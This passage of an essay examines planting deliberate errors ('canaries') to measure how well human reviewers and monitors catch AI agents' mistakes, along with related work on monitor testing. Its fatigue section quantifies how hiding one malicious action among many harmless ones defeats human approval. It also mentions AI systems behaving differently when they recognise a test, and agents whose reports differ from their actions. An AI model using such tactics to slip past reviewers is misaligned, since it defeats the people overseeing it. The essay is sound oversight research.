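The calculation assumes that real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. If the testers find 75% of planted bugs but only 30% of real ones, the six real bugs they found came from about 20, and 14 remain. The engineers would release a program with seven times as many bugs as they expected. Planting more bugs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Real errors can also be easier to catch than planted ones, as Fox and colleagues found with omissions in medical notes, so neither raising nor lowering the estimate is a safe correction.

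The estimate of remaining errors is also unreliable when real errors are very rare. In the 4,000 briefs it takes to see 40 canaries, the expected number of real errors is 0.4. A reviewer who catches 75% of real errors will find none about three times out of four, and the formula then gives an estimate of zero, however poor the reviewer is. For an AI system this reliable, an organisation can use canaries to estimate the reviewer's detection rate, but it needs results from hundreds of thousands of briefs to estimate how many errors remain.

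### Canaries that look artificial

An agent's code usually has a consistent style, and a line someone else inserted may not match it. Reviewers who learn to recognise the difference will catch canaries without reading the code. The best source of canaries is therefore the agent's own past mistakes, put back into similar work. Before using the canaries, an organisation can ask people who don't review for it to tell them apart from natural errors. If those people do better than chance, the canaries need to be more realistic.

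Canaries are hard to make subtle because subtle errors are often matters of opinion. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes and judge 125 actions that a coding agent might take. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. Scoring people on disputed cases like these would be unfair, so an organisation will tend to plant clear errors, which are also easier to catch. Detection rates from canaries are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

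Reviewers may also perform better when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues therefore expect tests with planted errors to overstate real-world detection, and they cite evidence that AI systems also change their behaviour when they recognise a test. For people, the effect may be partly welcome. A user who reads more closely because they suspect any action could be a planted error will also catch more real errors, as long as the suspicion lasts.

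### Canaries that reach users

An attacker could use a planted back door that every reviewer misses, so someone has to keep a list of the planted flaws and remove any that remain after review before they can do harm.

The organisation has to remove missed canaries very reliably, because they greatly outnumber missed errors. With one canary in every 100 briefs and a 75% detection rate, reviewers miss 25 canaries in every 10,000 briefs. If the canaries keep reviewers alert and raise the detection of real errors from 40% to 75%, they prevent 0.35 missed errors per 10,000 briefs, assuming one real error in that number. If a canary left in a brief does as much harm as a real error, the scheme is worthwhile only if the organisation removes more than 98.6% of the missed canaries.

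Software can do this almost perfectly when the work waits in a queue, as briefs and code changes usually do. Actions that take effect at once seem harder, but approval requests offer an easy solution. A program can show the user a false request, such as one to delete a folder of customer records, without connecting it to any command. Nothing happens whichever button the user presses. (The agent must not receive the answer either, or it might act on it.)

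Testing the whole chain is more dangerous because the flaw has to pass through the same systems as genuine work. Testers can instead plant flaws in copies of real transcripts and feed them to the monitors, since the copies cannot affect anything. This tests the monitors, the filter and the people who read flagged transcripts, but not whether a programmer would have noticed a back door while using the code.

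### Time and trust

If one in 100 items contains a planted error, reviewing those items takes about 1% of a reviewer's time, plus whatever time the reviewer spends investigating the errors they catch. An organisation can keep the investigation time short by telling the reviewer that an error was planted as soon as they flag it, as airports do when screeners flag fake weapons projected onto X-ray images.

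The loss of trust may be a bigger problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as workplace surveillance and warn that employers could use the data to evaluate performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. Reviewers who are given a target for catching planted errors will study what those errors look like and may have less time for other work.

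Telling staff that canaries exist and reporting results only for whole teams would remove much of the threat. But team-level reporting would rule out the response that Mitchell and colleagues propose, because an employer cannot offer a break or retraining to someone whose results it doesn't know. As a compromise, each reviewer could see their own results and ask for a break or training, while managers would see only the team's average. This would work only if reviewers had some reason to act on a bad result, and those with heavy workloads may ignore one.

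A company that reports the share of planted flaws that go undetected also has a conflict of interest, because it can improve its figure by planting easy ones. Two companies' figures can be compared only if the same testers plant flaws of similar difficulty at both. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data. Such evaluators would be better placed than the company's own staff to choose the flaws.

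### Asking people to review less

Planting errors adds to reviewers' workload, which some researchers would prefer to reduce. Turan simulated a guard, a program that decides which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review makes the reviewer two percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions after 50 reviews and a fifth after 65.

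Sending the reviewer more actions at first prevents harm and later causes it:

| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share of actions to send for approval | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the guard sends 88% of routine actions for approval, adding 50 harmless actions gives the attacker a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26% of routine actions, the attack doesn't begin to work until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

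These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says, and nobody has yet fitted that curve to real reviewers. The 125 actions were also deliberately difficult. About two-thirds needed approval or blocking, whereas nearly all the actions a real user sees are harmless.

Turan's model assumes that reviewers stop catching errors because each review uses up attention. If so, canaries make matters slightly worse, since each one is another review. The case for canaries assumes that attention fades because the reviewer never finds anything, in which case fewer reviews won't help much, and canaries may. An employer could test these explanations by randomly assigning reviewers to a lighter workload, canaries, both or neither, and comparing how many realistic test errors, of a different kind from the canaries, each group caught.

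Reducing the load also protects against sudden surges in flags. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Even when people start reviewing a flag quickly, they can take a long time to stop the agent. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person started to review it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. A test that measured only whether people caught the problem would have counted this as a success, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the delay too.

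### Random audits and other checks

A full audit of randomly chosen work has a clear advantage over planting errors, because it finds the errors that the system really makes. But it finds enough of them only if they are fairly common. If 5% of briefs contain an error, a careful audit of 800 will turn up about 40, as many as in the canary test above, so there is no need to plant any. If only one brief in 10,000 contains an error, an audit of 800 has an 8% chance of finding even one.

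Audits remain useful for rare errors because an auditor may find a kind of error that nobody had thought to plant. That kind can then be included in the next set of canaries. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' summaries of their work with the raw logs to find cases where an agent's account differs from what it did.

Two independent reviewers can also estimate how many errors remain without anyone planting errors. If one finds 12 errors in a report, the other finds 10, and eight of the errors are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same easy errors, much as the seeding formula's estimate is too low when planted errors are easier to find than real ones.

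Several of Mitchell and colleagues' other proposals change the task to make careless approval harder. The user might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's, or choose between several options. The agent might finish a whole unit of work and present all its changes together, which spares the user dozens of separate requests. Software could check whatever doesn't require judgement. These measures may help more than canaries, and they avoid deceiving anyone. But users may dislike the extra effort, and an employer who adopts these measures would still need a way to find out whether people catch more errors.

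### The law and current practice

The European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main safeguard for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, once these rules apply, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias. The Act sets no minimum detection rate and does not require anyone to plant errors. Mitchell and colleagues object that those who write such rules rarely consider whether a person could meet them at every decision. A company wanting to show that its overseers stay alert could use a record of the planted errors they caught and missed as evidence, though a poor record might count against it.

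Companies have let outsiders plant flaws to test their AI monitors. Apollo Research put failures of varying severity into records of real agents' work to see what two automatic reviewers, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, would miss. A member of METR, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed, according to ai.rud.is.

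Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who check work after the monitors do. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. A first test would need little new material, because the companies could mix the flawed records from Apollo's exercises into their own reviewers' queues.
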